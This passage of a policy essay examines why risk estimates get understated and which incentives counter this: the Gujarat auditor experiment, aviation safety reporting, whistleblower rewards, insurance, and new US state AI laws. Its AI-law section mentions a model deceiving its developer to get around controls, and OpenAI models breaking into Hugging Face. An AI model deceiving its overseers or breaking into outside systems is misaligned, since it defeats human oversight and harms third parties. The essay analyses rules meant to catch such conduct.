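| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

Once the second term dominates, a calculation that gives a smaller P(X | A) barely changes the total risk. An insider who presents P(X | A) as the whole risk therefore understates it, even if the argument is correct and the experiment is safe.

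A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but the CERN group's argument about exploding stars had around 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 3 in 1,000 chance of at least one error.

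A calculation can be wrong because of a flaw in its theory, its arithmetic or its model. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Los Alamos, which had been right that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, predicted that its Castle Bravo bomb of 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons. The designers had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

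P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. P(X | not A) would then have to be below 0.15%, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument. A physicist could fairly reply that most mistakes in a safety argument leave the world just as safe as before, as the mistakes in the RHIC reviews apparently did. That is a good reason to choose a figure far below 0.15%, but someone would still have to justify the figure.

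The formula also applies to its inventors' own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should believe the report's figure of 1 in a billion, and a 10% chance that the risk is really 1 in a million. The overall risk is then still about 1 in 10 million.

Adding a separate argument helps more than refining an existing one, provided the two don't fail together. The three arguments about black holes share some physics, so a single mistake could undermine all of them, just as one flood can disable all of a reactor's backup generators.

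## What makes understatement less rewarding

Brookhaven's safety review improved because outside critics found gaps in it. Most companies have no such critics and are checked instead by auditors they choose and pay. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested what happens when companies neither choose nor pay their auditors.

### Auditors the factory can't choose

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory hired its own auditor, though auditors had to requalify every two years, could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although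 a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for a new system, which ran for two years. They made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the readings.
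- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers repeated readings in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 28.8% | about 5.4% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
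| The same, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of soot and dust readings as above the limit, while the engineers reported 59%.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one. They probably knew their reports under the old system were wrong, so the experiment mainly tests how to discourage deliberate misstatement. People who sincerely believe a low figure may respond less, as the debaters did when researchers raised the prize for accuracy.

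Factories under the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group's about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11.

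The changes were tested together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors compulsory in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study. India's national rules of 2025 are looser. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that they provide for random assignment, but Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) adds that companies can also hire their own auditors and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines.

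Rechecking works for smoke because an engineer can measure it again ten days later, and supervisors could penalise banks for bad models only because trading losses soon exposed them. Nobody can check a reactor's core damage frequency in either way. A regulator could still pay a second team to repeat a calculation without seeing the first answer, though this would not help if both teams left out the same flood. If Japan's regulator had commissioned its own 20 earthquake waves for Hamaoka, it might have noticed that Chubu's were too weak.

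### Immunity for reporting a mistake

A plant's staff see their own mistakes every day, while an auditor visits for only a few days a year. Aviation has the best-known system for getting staff to report their mistakes. In October 1974 United Airlines had a close call and discussed it only within the company. That December a TWA crew approaching Washington made a similar mistake and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings.

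Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA, not to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that someone who filed a report broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if

- the violation was unintentional;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified;
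- the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years; and
- they sent the report within ten days of the violation or of when they should have noticed it.

A pilot who thinks somebody else may have seen a mistake is safer reporting it than keeping quiet. NASA removes names from the reports and destroys the originals. The director of its reporting programme told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the programme had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports.

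NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, bringing the total to 2,068,784. By then it had issued 7,436 safety alerts. AOPA, a pilots' association, credits the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight.

These reports can reveal a hazard but not how often it occurs. If pilots report 10% of their mistakes one year and 20% the next, the count doubles even if they make the same number of mistakes. Reports rose by 62% between 2020 and 2023, but airlines flew far less in 2020 because of the pandemic. The laboratory infection records have the same weakness. Immunity from penalties would give researchers a reason to report more infections, but it wouldn't show what share still went unreported.

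NASA also can't fix the problems it hears about. Its analysts pass warnings to the FAA and others, who may not act. The FAA had its own records of close encounters near Washington, and the 2025 collision still happened. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, so a similar scheme would have offered no immunity to a Chubu employee who wanted to confess. This kind of scheme does much less for people who think their employer's risk estimate is too low than for people who made a mistake.

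### Separating regulators from promoters

An official who must both expand and regulate an industry has a reason to doubt bad news about it. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and a separate agency took over nuclear energy development.

The old commission had withheld an alarming accident study, but the new regulator soon commissioned the review that discredited WASH-1400's summary. This suggests that the split helped, but it is only one case, and public pressure on the industry was growing anyway.

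The reform also left much of the old staff in place. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator's work. We would expect this if sincere beliefs outlast the incentives that produced them, as they did among the advisers who had lost their bonuses. Separating regulation from promotion removes one motive for understatement, but the regulator still depends on companies for data, as Japan's did at Hamaoka.

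### Paying people who speak up

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended whistleblower rewards to American securities law. Someone who gives the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) original information that leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. In 2023 the agency awarded one person about $279 million. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, and companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the SEC.

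The best evidence that rewards work comes from the older False Claims Act, under which employees exposed far more fraud in health care than elsewhere. Rewards can also tempt an employee to delay reporting, because the reward grows with the fraud. The SEC can reduce an award if the delay was unreasonable.

Securities law helps with catastrophic risk only when a company has misled investors. An employee who showed that a reactor company had hidden a flood study might collect millions, but one who argued that the company's honestly published estimate was ten times too low would collect nothing, even if they were right. The same rules apply to AI companies that sell shares to the public, but it is hard to show that investors had no warning when a prospectus mentions human extinction.

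### Larger liability and compulsory insurance

Larger liability narrows the payoff gap, and compulsory insurance also gives an insurer a financial reason to check the firm's risk estimate. The firm in the first section makes a yearly profit of $20 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. If the law required it to carry $10 billion of insurance, a premium that just covered the expected loss would be $10 million a year. An insurer that believed the firm's figure of 1 in 6,000 would charge only $1.7 million and lose over $8 million a year on average.

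The plant would still make a profit at the correct premium. Removing that profit would take about $20 billion of cover, which is roughly the most that commercial insurers could provide, according to the estimate Trout used for AI companies. That would leave $80 billion of the damage uninsured. Insurers can also go bankrupt, which limits their losses, and they may collect premiums for decades before learning that they charged too little. Small Texas drillers improved after the 2001 insurance law, which is encouraging, but their accidents were common enough for insurers to price.

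No company or insurer could pay for the damage from a pandemic that killed millions, but liability can still encourage precautions against smaller accidents with the same causes.

### What the new AI laws use

Three American states now have laws for developers of the most powerful AI models, and the strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois followed in July with the first state law to require independent audits.

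| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |

California and Illinois also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

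These laws require companies to report far less than pilots report. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an incident generally counts as critical only if it causes death, injury or some other harm from a catastrophic risk. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Illinois uses almost the same definition. Many near misses would therefore go unreported. For example, OpenAI's models are not known to have hurt anyone when they broke into Hugging Face, so a similar break-in might not have to be reported unless it met the exception.

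The reports are also exempt from public records requests. California must publish anonymised summaries starting in January 2027, and a late draft of the Illinois law would require the same there starting in January 2029. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with officials, but it leaves outside researchers without the details they need to estimate the risk.

SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety incidents when they have reasonable cause for warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for warnings and report them to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

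The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in the law. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangers. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if they reasonably believe it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act on such reports. The state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though the employee can also sue.

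Other violations of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives New York's maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California doesn't reward whistleblowers, and a reward of even 30% of its largest fine would be $300,000, less than a fifth of what Daniel Kokotajlo's OpenAI shares were reportedly worth.

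The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Under the EU AI Act's timetable, the directive has applied to reports of violations of that Act since 2 August 2026. It may still not cover reports of a danger that breaks no rule.

The Illinois audits resemble the old system in Gujarat. In the late draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The draft prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits payment that depends on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the developer also retains the auditor under the enacted law. An auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. With perhaps five large clients in the market, losing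 one could cost an auditor a fifth of its business. But the developer must publish a redacted version of the report, and an AI auditor's reputation may be worth more than that of a small firm measuring factory smoke.

The audit mainly checks whether a company has followed the law and its own safety framework. A company could pass with a risk estimate that is far too low if it followed its procedures and made the estimate in good faith. California's legislators considered requiring audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but dropped the requirement from the final law.

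No AI company has yet had an audit under the Illinois law, and none of the three states assigns auditors at random, pays them from a common pool or requires a second team to repeat their work. The states also don't require AI developers to insure against catastrophes or give their staff immunity for reporting near misses. Random assignment and pooled pay would be fairly easy to add, since each developer could pay a fee to the state, which would draw an auditor by lot. Rechecking would be harder, because a second team could repeat a test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon but couldn't measure the chance that somebody will use it to do so.
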